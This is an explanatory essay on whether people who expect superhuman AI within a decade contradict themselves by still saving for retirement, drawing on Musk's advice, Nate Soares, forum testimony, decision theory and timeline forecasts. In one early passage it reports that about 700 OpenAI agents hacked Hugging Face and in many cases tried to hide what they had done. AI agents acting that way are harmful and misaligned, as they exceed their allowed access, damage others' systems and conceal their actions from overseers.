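# Expecting superhuman AI soon while planning finances as usual: are the two consistent?

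## Who expects superhuman AI soon, and what do they do and advise about money?

Some AI researchers, executives and commentators expect AI to surpass people at almost all intellectual work within about ten years, and to transform the economy when it does. Many of them still handle money conventionally, by paying into pensions, advising others to save, or running companies on cautious budgets. Critics take this as a sign that they don't believe their own forecasts. Critics are also harsh about a smaller group who have stopped saving for old age.

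Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The two may not arrive together, since a system could outdo the best mathematicians and programmers for several years while hospitals, building sites and tax offices changed slowly. People would still have to pay rent during those years. A person's timeline is the set of probabilities they assign to the dates when such AI might arrive. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2036 has a short timeline, because much of the probability falls within about ten years. That person also gives a 50% chance that it will arrive later or never, which is easy to forget when people quote a timeline as a single year.

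Ordinary financial planning is what a standard adviser recommends, namely an emergency fund, retirement saving, diversified investment, insurance and limited debt. In a typical version, Ted Jenkin, an American adviser with almost 35 years in the business, advised people in Fox News' *Elon Musk says you can skip retirement savings* to keep funding their retirement accounts, take the employer's matching contribution, build a reserve, invest every month, pay down expensive debt, diversify, and review the plan once a year. For many Americans the central item is the 401(k), an employer-run retirement account with tax advantages and, usually, a penalty for withdrawals before age 59½. Ordinary planning assumes an ordinary world, where jobs, prices and pensions work much as they do now, so people will need at seventy the money they put aside at forty.

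Short timelines have a wider audience in late 2026 than they had two years earlier, mostly because of what has happened since. *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* (Wong, 2026) dates the start of the present alarm to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced a "reasoning model" trained to work through long problems in science, mathematics and coding. Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek raced to launch their own. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) recounts two later events. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instruction, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Why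 AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Geoffrey Hinton has estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at around 10%, and that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put it at more than 10%. Anyone who accepts these odds would find it hard to rule out very powerful AI within the same ten years, though neither estimate gives a date for superhuman AI.

### Elon Musk's advice and the replies to it

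Elon Musk has given the best-known financial advice based on a short AI timeline. In January 2026 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told listeners of the podcast *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because it would not matter. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the forecast behind this advice. Musk predicts that AI will surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 and that humanoid robots will eventually outnumber people. He expects jobs to disappear, starting with white-collar ones, and thought AI could already do half or more of the work that does not involve "shaping atoms". He predicts that output will then grow past anything people now think of as abundance, that everyone will receive an income large enough to have whatever they want, and that a person's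 standard of living will no longer depend on wages or savings. GOBankingRates' *Elon Musk Says You Don’t Need To Worry About Saving for Retirement* reports that on another podcast, with Senator Ted Cruz, Musk spoke of tens of billions of robots providing any good or service for next to nothing.

Musk hedged the January version a little. He admitted he was more optimistic than most people and warned of social unrest and a crisis of meaning. IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'* points out that he also attached a condition, saying that saving for retirement would be irrelevant if what he and his host had predicted was true. On 29 October 2026, an X user wrote that they were not stressing over their "questionable financial decisions" because most of it would not matter in a few years. Musk replied, this time without the condition, that saving for the distant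 future was "pointless with the advent of super intelligent abundance", according to NDTV's *Elon Musk With $868 Billion Net Worth Says Saving Money For Future* (2026).

The post gave no date for the abundance and no account of how it would reach people. In an interview with *The Economist*, Musk had estimated that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years and called an age of abundance the most likely outcome. These are separate forecasts, and the advice depends on the second. Calling abundance "most likely" also allows for other outcomes, and a saver would want to know how likely those are.

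Financial planners and economists answered both statements, and nearly all of them told people to keep saving. They gave different reasons, and the differences matter to whether someone who expects superhuman AI soon and still saves is being inconsistent.

Some doubt the forecast. Dan Galli, a planner in Massachusetts, recalled that the futuristic promises of his childhood had only partly come true in sixty years (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Retraite : Elon Musk dit d’arrêter d’épargner*, 2026, summarising a Yahoo Finance column). This is a reason to expect superhuman AI later than Musk does, but it doesn't apply to someone who has looked at the evidence and concluded that it will come soon.

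A larger number accept that AI may produce great wealth but doubt that it will reach everybody. Jenkin says Musk's picture requires the technology to arrive on schedule, the gains to spread broadly, and governments to adapt smoothly. Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist at the New Zealand fund manager Simplicity, also distinguished creating wealth from distributing it in Radio New Zealand's *Should you take Elon Musk’s advice not to save for retirement?* (2026). Rupert Carlyon, who founded the investment firm Koura, added that somebody has to fund a universal income and that the wealthy have shown no desire to pay higher taxes for one. Ekaterina Abramova, who teaches machine learning at London Business School, likewise said that governments would have to redistribute the gains for prosperity to be widespread. She was one of seven specialists whom Business Insider interviewed in January and whose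 views IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026) collects. This objection is much harder for a believer to dismiss, because it applies even if the technology arrives. A person could be certain of superhuman AI by 2030 and still not know whether their government would pay them anything in 2035.

Bloomberg columnist Allison Schrager went furthest in working through the possible futures. In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* (Schrager 2026), a column of 27 January that Advisor Perspectives carried in full, she calls herself an AI optimist and says she is invested in AI through an index fund. If AI resembles the railways, the telegraph and electricity, she expects markets to rise, but probably not enough to make up for how little Americans save. Those inventions transformed life, yet American growth averaged just under 2% a year between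 1850 and 1929. If AI speeds up invention itself and finds a cure for cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for, and the wages of human carers will probably rise. If the data centres never pay off, share prices will fall for years, the government will collect less tax and people will plainly need savings. She agrees that saving has no point if AI kills everyone, but she considers that far less likely and no basis for a retirement strategy. She treats saving as a hedge that pays off if one's main expectation turns out to be wrong.

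Schrager's list is useful, but it leaves out the future that Musk describes. In her most favourable case, people still pay other people to look after them, because she doubts that robots can replace human company. Musk claims that machines will supply care, along with everything else, at almost no cost. She also leaves out extinction because she considers it improbable, a reason that a reader who gives it a 50% chance will not accept. Schrager shows that someone with her probabilities should save, but not whether someone with Musk's or Soares's probabilities should.

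The simplest reply to Musk, from a columnist at Money Talks News, is to ask "what if he's wrong", which doesn't require estimating probabilities. If Musk is right and you saved anyway, you have some spare money in a world of plenty. If he is wrong and you stopped saving, you may be 75 and living on Social Security, the American state pension, which paid the average retired worker $2,071 a month at the end of 2025. Saving is clearly the safer choice because doing it needlessly does little harm, while the harm from stopping is permanent. Jenkin estimates that stopping for ten years would cost a 40-year-old hundreds of thousands of dollars, which is correct for a fairly serious saver. Ten annual payments of $10,000, earning 5% a year above inflation, would come to about $126,000 at age 50 and, if left alone until 67, about $288,000 in today's money.

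The comparison assumes that saving means giving up almost nothing. That may be about right for a household that would otherwise fritter the money away. But a person who would have spent the $100,000 on a year off with small children, or given it to a cause they think urgent, gives up something real. The comparison also leaves out the possibility that the saver won't live to use the money.

Several of those who replied to Musk manage investments or sell insurance, and the Money Talks News column recommends a service for finding advisers on a page that may earn the publisher commission. They would give the same advice to keep saving if AI did not exist. But Business Insider heard much the same view from Alicia Munnell and Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College's Center for Retirement Research and Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School, who study pensions and do not depend on fees from savers.

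### Those who have stopped

Unlike Musk, who tells people not to save because they will be rich, Nate Soares does not save because he expects to be dead. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that has spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. He and the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a podcast interview that Gioino reported in October 2026, Soares said that he still had the 401(k) from his time at Google but had not contributed for a decade. When asked, he agreed that there was a better than even chance that humanity would be gone within ten years.

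Soares had given the same account the year before. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (The Atlantic, 21 August 2025), reports that he put nothing into his 401(k) because he did not expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, gave a different reason. He expected the world to be fully automated by the time he could draw on any retirement fund, if people were still around.

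Extinction would make savings worthless to the saver, but the effect of full automation is less certain. If machines do all the work, wages may vanish while the owners of the machines do very well, and a retirement account full of shares could then matter more than ever. Or a public scheme may provide for everyone, making the account unnecessary. So Hendrycks's reason for not counting on retirement funds depends on assumptions about ownership and government as well as about AI.

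Soares's position fits his forecast more closely than anyone else's in this debate, but the fit is not perfect. His figure of "more than 50%" may still leave a sizeable chance that people are here in 2036. The chance that they are still here when he reaches retirement age can be no higher than that, and he did not put a number on it. He has also kept the old account. The contributions he skipped in 2016 would by now have had ten years to grow. That does not show he was wrong to skip them, but he has given up that possible growth. He also told his interviewer that he does everything he can to prevent doom and does not think it inevitable. If he used Hinton's 10% instead of his own figure, there would be a 90% chance that people are still here in 2036, and the case for stopping contributions would be far weaker.

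### What other believers report

Apart from these public figures, most of the testimony comes from two internet forums. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning where people have argued over AI risk for years. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Users of both have asked one another how expecting superhuman AI soon affects a budget.

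Respondents to the LessWrong thread *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* differed widely. One wrote that retirement planning was pointless because everybody would be dead soon. A programmer who had lived very frugally to retire early had given that up and now spent more. Another respondent had kept their plan to retire early, mainly because having savings made them less anxious, but was also planning a long-postponed trip to Thailand. Someone who put the chance of a good outcome at about 94% still held a broad index fund, for the unlikely combination in which AI turns out safe, the state pays little or no basic income, shares still earn a return and money is still useful.

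The fullest answer came from a recently qualified doctor in India, who thought it more likely than not that they would be dead by their forties but described their financial decisions as conservative. The doctor reasoned that if superhuman AI comes quickly, present savings will hardly matter if it goes well and won't matter at all if it goes badly. Their own money would make a difference only if progress is slow and machines take people's jobs for years before anything better replaces those jobs. The doctor therefore saves for that future, despite considering it less likely than the others. Their forecast is almost as pessimistic as Soares's, but they draw the opposite practical conclusion.

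On the Effective Altruism Forum, too, some contributors say they have opted out of workplace pensions, while others say they still save for retirement but spend more freely than they used to. In his March 2025 post *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, David Denkenberger found that people who expect superhuman AI soon recommended everything from saving nothing to saving more than usual, and he argued for saving less. A commenter in another forum discussion, *Rational retirement plans*, argues that short timelines might justify saving less, but probably not saving nothing, because reaching retirement age with no savings would be bad enough to guard against even if one thinks it unlikely.

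Nobody knows how typical any of this is. There appears to be no published survey that asks AI researchers or laboratory staff how much they save, or compares them with people of the same age and income who have no view about AI. The available anecdotes are self-selected, since people whose plans have changed have more to write about than people who kept saving as before. The closest thing to evidence about a whole workplace is a single second-hand remark. A forum contributor recalls an AI safety researcher saying at a party in 2022 that none of his colleagues took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it.

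A lack of savings is poor evidence that someone expects superhuman AI soon. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 55% of American adults had three months' expenses set aside for an emergency. According to Money Talks News, 35% of those not yet retired thought in 2025 that their retirement saving was on track. Very few of the others can have fallen short because they expected superhuman AI. An engineer at an AI company with an empty pension may expect it soon, or may have the same reasons for not saving as most people. A full pension is slightly more informative because it takes some effort to build, but almost anyone would want an employer's matching contribution, whatever they expect from AI.

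### The charge

One accusation against people who expect superhuman AI soon but keep saving is that they do not mean what they say. Charlie Warzel wrote in *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* (The Atlantic, August 2025) that if you truly believe machine superintelligence is coming soon, the rational response is probably some mixture of building a bunker, quitting your job and joining the cause. He added that it is hard to care about tariffs or getting a degree when the world as we know it is about to change forever. Pam Krueger, who founded a service that matches people with financial advisers, raised the same point about her own savings. In a column summarised by La Nouvelle Tribune, she asked why, if she believed Musk, she would not empty her 401(k) and spend it all now. She answered that neither she nor her reader is Elon Musk.

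Few people think a bunker would help against a superintelligence, so pensions are the better example. The argument is that saving for retirement means giving up holidays, time or donations today for spending power thirty years from now. Someone who expects AI within ten years to kill everybody, make goods almost free, or sweep away the institutions that pay pensions should expect almost no benefit from saving. People who learn that they have a few years to live do not usually increase their pension contributions. So when a forecaster says the world will be unrecognisable by 2035 but keeps saving for 2055, the likeliest explanations are unflattering. The forecaster's real probability may be far lower than the one given in public. The forecast may serve to raise money or attention, or it may be something the forecaster says among friends but never applies to financial decisions. Listeners should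 then discount the forecast, which matters because the same people ask governments and investors to act on it.

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that choices show what a person wants or believes better than words do. Others have applied it to companies and markets as well as households. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects extremely capable AI within a few years and is cautious about how much computing power to buy. Jeff Kaufman, who takes short timelines seriously, advises people to keep using retirement accounts. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked why those who fear a catastrophe do not bet against the stock market.

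Critics accuse Musk of inconsistency because he accumulates wealth while telling others not to. One X user suggested that if money was pointless, Musk could hand his over. Dean Anderson, founder of the New Zealand firm Kernel Wealth, told Radio New Zealand that a man who places all value on owning assets was accidentally proving the case for saving. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Musk's fortune consists largely of shares in companies he runs, and he would want to control those companies even if he never needed the money.

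Critics accuse believers who keep saving of insincerity, but advisers also criticize those who stop. Jenkin called Musk's advice "reckless", and Nicholas Juhle, chief investment officer at Greenleaf Trust, told GOBankingRates that it was irresponsible. A critic can consistently hold both views: that acting on the forecast is reckless because the forecast is wrong, and that anyone who sincerely believed it would act on it. Jenkin and Juhle's criticism depends only on the first claim. The charge of insincerity depends on the second, and the case of the Indian doctor, who expects an early death and saves anyway, directly challenges it.

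## When would a forecast and a financial plan contradict each other?

The Indian doctor's forecast and savings don't necessarily clash, because a forecast alone can't settle what someone should do with their money. A forecast is a set of probabilities, such as 60% for extinction, 25% for abundance and 15% for an ordinary world. A plan's expected value is the sum of how much it helps or hurts in each future, weighted by that future's probability. This value depends on how much the person would mind being poor at 75 and on what they would otherwise do with the money, and the forecast covers neither. Forecast and plan contradict each other when no values the person could plausibly hold would make the plan worth its cost.

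Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, gave this way of thinking its modern form in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He took an old idea, that the lowest odds at which people will accept a bet measure how strongly they believe something, and extended it to the rest of life. Anyone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that a train will run. Ramsey also imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who could give directions. Whether the traveller walks over to ask depends on how tiresome the walk is, how bad it would be to end up in the wrong place, and how confident the traveller already is. Even a traveller who is 80% sure of the road may sensibly ask if the walk is short and a mistake would be serious.

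### A break-even example

Suppose that someone gives up 1 unit of enjoyment now by saving for retirement, and that they would lose 10 units if they reached an ordinary old age without savings. Suppose also that savings would make no difference after an upheaval caused by AI, because everyone would be either dead or rich.

| | Ordinary old age | Upheaval |
|---|---|---|
| Save | −1 | −1 |
| Don't save | −10 | 0 |

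A saver loses 1 whatever happens. If p is the probability of an ordinary old age, a non-saver loses 10p on average, so saving is better whenever p is above 10%. For a person who is 85% sure of upheaval, p is 15%. They would lose 1.5 on average without savings and 1 with them, so they should save. If they became 95% sure, their average loss without savings would fall to 0.5 and they should stop saving. In general, the break-even probability is the loss from saving divided by the loss that saving prevents.

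The severity of the upheaval doesn't affect the answer. If extinction counts as −1,000, both entries in the right-hand column fall by 1,000 and the gap between them is still 1. Someone who fears extinction can consistently plan for a pension, because the pension has no effect on whether humanity survives. The comparison changes if the money could reduce the danger, because someone who thinks a donation would do that must give up whatever it might have achieved in order to save. If they value that at 3 units, they should save only if the chance of an ordinary old age is above 30%, so a person who is 85% sure of upheaval should donate.

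A reader's comment on the newsletter Strange Loop Canon shows how much financial advice depends on which outcomes a forecast includes. The commenter supposes that AI will either kill everyone suddenly or make everyone unimaginably rich, and says that in that case people should not save for retirement and should borrow as much as they can. The advice against saving follows from the assumption, because neither outcome is an ordinary future. With the costs in the table, a 15% chance of an ordinary old age is enough to make saving the better choice.

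The "what if he's wrong" reply to Musk has the opposite fault. It works only if the chance that he is wrong is large enough, even though it seems to need no probabilities. If someone thought the chance of an ordinary old age was one in a thousand, their average loss from not saving would be 0.01, a hundredth of the loss from saving.

The calculation can also justify a decision to stop saving. Soares puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50%, and if the figures in the table applied to him, 50% would not be enough to justify stopping. But the 10 is invented. If Soares expects to work into his seventies, or would not much mind living on little, the harm of going without savings might be only 2. An even chance of an ordinary old age would then be the break-even point. Soares and the doctor could therefore make similar forecasts and opposite financial choices, and both be consistent.

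The example treats saving as all or nothing. In practice people also choose how much to save, and a forecast far too weak to make them stop saving can still lead them to save less.

### Incoherence

People who say that believers don't act on their forecasts may mean any of three things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. They may mean that the forecaster is incoherent, because no set of probabilities and values would support both the forecast and the plan. They may mean that the forecaster is insincere and makes the forecast for attention or profit. Or they may mean that the forecaster believes the forecast but hasn't acted on it, out of habit or weakness of will.

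A single choice, such as contributing to a pension, almost never proves incoherence, because it fits many combinations of how likely someone thinks upheaval is and how much they would suffer without savings. Someone with the costs in the table can be up to 90% sure of upheaval and still have reason to save. Someone who would suffer five times as much without savings, perhaps because they have no family and could not go on working, can be up to 98% sure.

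Philosophers have made much the same complaint about revealed preference in general. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) borrows the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's later choices badly. Inferring what people want from what they choose requires knowing what they believe. Standard models of consumer choice avoid this problem by assuming that people's beliefs about the options are correct.

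Critics of AI forecasters infer a forecaster's beliefs from the forecaster's conduct, so they have to know what the forecaster values. Most of them seem to assume that the forecaster's values are much like their own. That is reasonable up to a point, since hardly anyone wants to be destitute at 75, but the assumption is far too rough to distinguish someone who is 85% sure of upheaval from someone who is 60% sure.

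The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected to the method itself. If economists define a person's preference as whatever the person chooses, then an egoist, an altruist and a political militant all appear to be maximising their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. Sen wrote that this approach "presumes both too little and too much": too little because there is evidence about what people want besides their choices, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the person's own welfare may be only one.

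Pension contributions are often compromises of this kind. A spouse may insist on them. The LessWrong user kept a plan to retire early mainly because having savings made them less anxious, and they get that benefit now, whatever happens in 2035. If the calm is worth 0.8 of a unit, the net loss from saving is only 0.2, and they should save even if they think an ordinary old age has only a 3% chance.

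The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000) that revealed preference is an unclear notion, and he wanted economists to abandon it. Beck also opposes it, but reports that it still has considerable influence among economists and that several philosophers have recently defended it. It appeals to economists partly because choices are the main evidence they have. Critics of AI forecasters can fairly point to choices too, since anyone can announce a probability without risking anything. Having a pension is evidence against a saver's claim to be virtually certain of upheaval, unless the saver has unusual reasons for wanting a pension, but it is only weak evidence against a claim to be 70% or 80% sure.

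A critic needs at least two conflicting choices to show incoherence. Suppose someone buys a pension that costs 1 unit and would spare them a loss of 10 in an ordinary old age. They also refuse an insurance policy that costs 1 unit and would spare them a loss of 20 in that same old age, because they think AI will have changed everything by then. The pension makes sense only if the chance of an ordinary old age is above 10%, and the refusal makes sense only if it is below 5%, so no single probability justifies both choices.

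Ramsey came to roughly this view in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, which gave up the psychological reading in his earlier essay and treated probability as a condition of consistency for people who act to maximise expected utility. A critic who takes this view has to find out whether any single set of probabilities and values fits everything the forecaster does, not how certain the forecaster feels.

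Even two conflicting choices may not show that someone is inconsistent. Sen points out that when time passes between choices, it is hard to tell inconsistency from a change of taste. Beliefs can change too, so someone who refused the insurance in March and joined the pension in October may have decided over the summer that superhuman AI will arrive later than they had thought.

### Insincerity

Some critics do claim that the forecasts are insincere. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, the writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), dismissed concern about intelligent machines as a distraction or, worse, "a cynical marketing ploy". A company that sells AI gains if investors think its product will soon be immensely powerful, whether or not its executives believe this. The executives' pension contributions don't help show which of them believe it, because rich people lose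 so little by funding a pension.

A forecast with a definite date is easier to test. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host in California, taught that on 21 May 2011 the saved would rise to heaven, while everyone else would suffer on earth until God destroyed it that October. Either way, money would be useless after 21 May. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment from the weeks before that date, in which Camping's followers chose between $5 at once and sums of up to $500 payable four weeks later. Nearly all of them preferred the $5 to any later sum on offer. A comparison group of Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return soon but set no date, were about as patient as people in ordinary laboratory studies.

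Ordinary impatience aside, a person who prefers $5 now to $500 in four weeks must think the later money has less than about a 1% chance of being any use. Augenblick and colleagues had heard of followers who spent their savings or wound down their businesses, but people may make public sacrifices partly to impress one another, whereas the choices in the experiment were private. *The demand for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Tyler Cowen co-founded, concluded that such groups "really mean it, at least in the experimental context".

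The same offer would be a weaker test of most AI forecasters. Someone who is 85% sure that money will be worthless by a certain date should accept anything above about $33 after that date in place of $5 now, because 15% of $33 is about $5. Waiting for the $500 would therefore be consistent with being 85% sure, though not with being certain. A better test would find the smallest later sum they would accept instead of $5 now, and it would need a forecaster willing to name the date. Stock market bets are more complicated because they also depend on what other investors come to believe.

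Camping's followers acted on their forecast and were wrong. Similarly, Soares's decision to stop saving is some evidence that he means what he says, but it gives nobody else a reason to expect extinction. Stopping isn't always good evidence of sincerity, either. The Strange Loop Canon commenter had met people who proudly said they weren't saving because of AI, and remarked that people have long made thin excuses for not saving.

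### Weakness of will and habit

People can also sincerely believe something and fail to live by it. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) describes visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. They believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, yet many become dizzy and afraid. Gendler once borrowed cash from a friend because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. She calls the automatic mixture of impressions, feelings and impulses at work in such cases "alief". She distinguishes it from lying, self-deception, doubt and forgetting, because people can have the true belief vividly in mind while they act against it.

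Alief, Gendler's term for an automatic response that can conflict with belief, could explain why believers in short timelines seem so calm. Someone may find the arguments for superhuman AI by 2030 convincing and still feel no alarm, because nothing in their daily routine triggers it. Alief explains pension choices less well. Gendler holds that people bet according to what they believe, and choosing a pension contribution is much more like placing a bet than like flinching at a sheer drop. So by her account a considered contribution is evidence of belief, though the person may believe only that there is a 15% chance of an ordinary old age.

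Many contributions, however, are hardly choices, because an employer deducts them by default and the employee hasn't looked at the account for years. In *Resisting Aliefs* (2012), Kwong argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. This simpler view seems sufficient here. If an employee believes that changing the contribution would take an afternoon of paperwork, and would rather do something else, that belief and preference explain why the contribution stays the same.

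In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that every such case has a yes-or-no answer. He imagines Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad and can argue well for this, but trembles on the battlefield. Some philosophers, including Gendler, say people like Kaipeng believe what they judge. Others say they believe the opposite, switch back and forth, or believe both. Schwitzgebel thinks believing something means being disposed to speak, reason, feel and act in a range of ways. Kaipeng has only some of these dispositions, so he is between believing and not believing, and an accurate description of him would say which ones he has.

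Critics who say that pension savers don't really believe their forecasts are in effect choosing the view that conduct overrides judgement. Schwitzgebel allows a plain yes or no about whether someone believes something when the purpose is narrow enough. For example, someone who wants to know how a forecaster reads the evidence can go by the forecaster's considered judgement, while a charity hoping the forecaster will give up a salary to work for it should look at conduct. Schwitzgebel adds that a single number often describes a person's confidence poorly, which is a problem for both Ramsey's method and the critics. A forecaster may argue like someone who is 85% sure of upheaval but plan like someone who is 20% sure, and averaging the two figures wouldn't accurately describe either behaviour.

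Defenders can take such excuses too far. A skater who thinks the ice is thin may have a good excuse for not warning others, such as not having seen them. But Schwitzgebel insists that excuses must have a limit, because with enough of them anyone could count as believing anything. Hedging is a good excuse for a pension. But if a forecaster needs separate excuses for the pension, the thirty-year mortgage, the choice of career and the children's education, the claim to believe the forecast is very weak.

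The most common explanation may be that people have never connected their opinion about AI with a pension form they filled in when they started a job. In an earlier paper that Gendler quotes, Schwitzgebel lists failure to think things through among the causes of in-between belief. One way to find out is to ask them. Someone who then changes their contribution had not made the connection. Someone who explains that the pension is for the 15% chance of an ordinary old age is hedging. Someone who agrees that they ought to change their contribution but has not done so a year later is weak-willed, though they may have been sincere about AI all along.

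### Advising others

Good advice depends on the listener's circumstances, so it can reasonably differ from the forecaster's own conduct, though forecasters are also criticized for this. Suppose an adviser gives an ordinary old age only a 5% chance. She owns her house and could easily find work at seventy, so having no pension would be five times as bad for her as the sacrifice of saving now. Saving is worthwhile for her only if the chance is above 20%, so she stops. She is advising a cleaner with no other assets, for whom an old age without savings would be 40 times as bad as the sacrifice of saving. Saving is worthwhile for the cleaner if the chance is above 2.5%, so the adviser should tell the cleaner to save even if she relies entirely on her own forecast.

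The listener may also have different beliefs. If the cleaner has heard the arguments about AI and still thinks an ordinary old age is 70% likely, the adviser has to give that estimate some weight, since the adviser could be wrong and the cleaner would suffer for it. Public advice needs even more caution, because the speaker can't adjust it to each listener and some listeners will have only their savings to live on. So Jeff Kaufman's advice to use retirement accounts is consistent with expecting short timelines, and would be even if he had closed his own accounts.

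Musk's position is the reverse of the careful adviser's. He would lose nothing noticeable if his forecast failed, while many of the people he addressed could lose their only protection against poverty. Because he is so wealthy, whether he saves or spends is almost useless as evidence of what he believes, and his wealth gives his listeners no reason to follow his advice. Pam Krueger remarked that neither she nor her reader is Elon Musk, which is a sound reply to his advice even for someone who shares most of his forecast.

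If a forecaster advises someone to do something different from what he does himself, a difference in their circumstances or beliefs should justify it. If his sister has the same income, savings and health, and agrees with him about AI, he should advise her to do what he does. If he tells her to keep up her pension after cancelling his own, or the other way round, he owes her an explanation.

### What would be different without the forecast?

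Whether a forecaster has a pension is a poor test of whether they believe their forecast, because many different forecasts support having one. A better test is to ask which of their choices would be different if they did not hold the forecast.

Someone who gives an ordinary old age a 15% chance and someone who gives it 95% should differ only over precautions whose break-even points fall between those two probabilities. Both should take any precaution that breaks even below 15% and refuse any that breaks even above 95%. The basic pension in the example breaks even at 10%, so both pay into it. If an employer matches every contribution, the same pension costs the employee half as much and breaks even at 5%, so taking the match is even weaker evidence of what someone forecasts. Extra, unmatched contributions that would turn an adequate retirement into a comfortable one might cost 1 unit and gain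 3. They would break even at 33%, so only the person at 95% should make them. A long professional training that pays off only after twenty years might also fall between the two probabilities.

Several of the people who described their plans online pass this test. The programmer had been living frugally in order to retire early, and stopped. Some Effective Altruism Forum contributors still save but spend more freely than before. Warzel's list of rational responses was a test of this kind, though a bunker was a poor example. Joining the cause, as Soares has done for a career, was a better one.

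The financial choices also have to be relevant to the belief in question. Strange Loop Canon notes that some people, when asked why they don't act on their fear of AI, answer that they bought shares in the chipmaker Nvidia and got rich. They were betting that AI would become important, and someone who thought AI was harmless could have made the same bet.

Nobody can observe what a person would have done without the forecast. The closest substitutes are what they did before they adopted it and what they change when they revise it. Both are imperfect, since someone who started spending more at forty may have done so because they had a child, not because they became convinced about AI.

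If a person who expects superhuman AI soon has exactly the same financial plan they would have without that forecast, that needs explaining. A person who spends everything they earn on rent and food has no financial decisions for the forecast to change. For someone else, the futures in which AI makes savings useless may roughly balance those in which it makes them more valuable. Otherwise, the person most likely hasn't thought the matter through or doesn't believe the forecast nearly as strongly as they say.

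The Indian doctor's conservative finances may look just like those of a colleague who never thinks about AI, but the doctor says they are meant to cover a slow transition with few jobs. That explanation can be checked, because money for a long period without work has to be available during the next ten or fifteen years. The doctor should therefore hold more in accessible savings than the colleague does, and less in a pension that pays nothing until old age.

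## What can uncertainty about timing justify?

The doctor is saving for a slow transition, so the right amount depends on how many more years of ordinary life to expect. If a forecast of superhuman AI "by 2030" gives the forecaster's median, the expected number is usually more than four, because half of the probability lies after 2030 and could stretch over decades, while the other half has to fit between now and then.

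A median also differs from the single most likely year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the most likely year for AI that could do most office jobs is 2031, but his median is 2034. Newspapers have confused the two. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group later objected, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several newspapers had compared its forecasters' old most likely year with their newer medians, and so misreported how far their views had moved.

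### Current forecasts

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said he expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use any software that people use for digital work. He had a hunch, at about 50/50, that this would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 90% at one point and at 95% to 99% at another. When he said 90%, he attributed half of the remaining 10% to upheavals, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and the other half to doubt about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

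In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He treats superhuman AI as a separate, later step and gives even odds that it will follow within four years of AGI.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast on 10 November 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human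 researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

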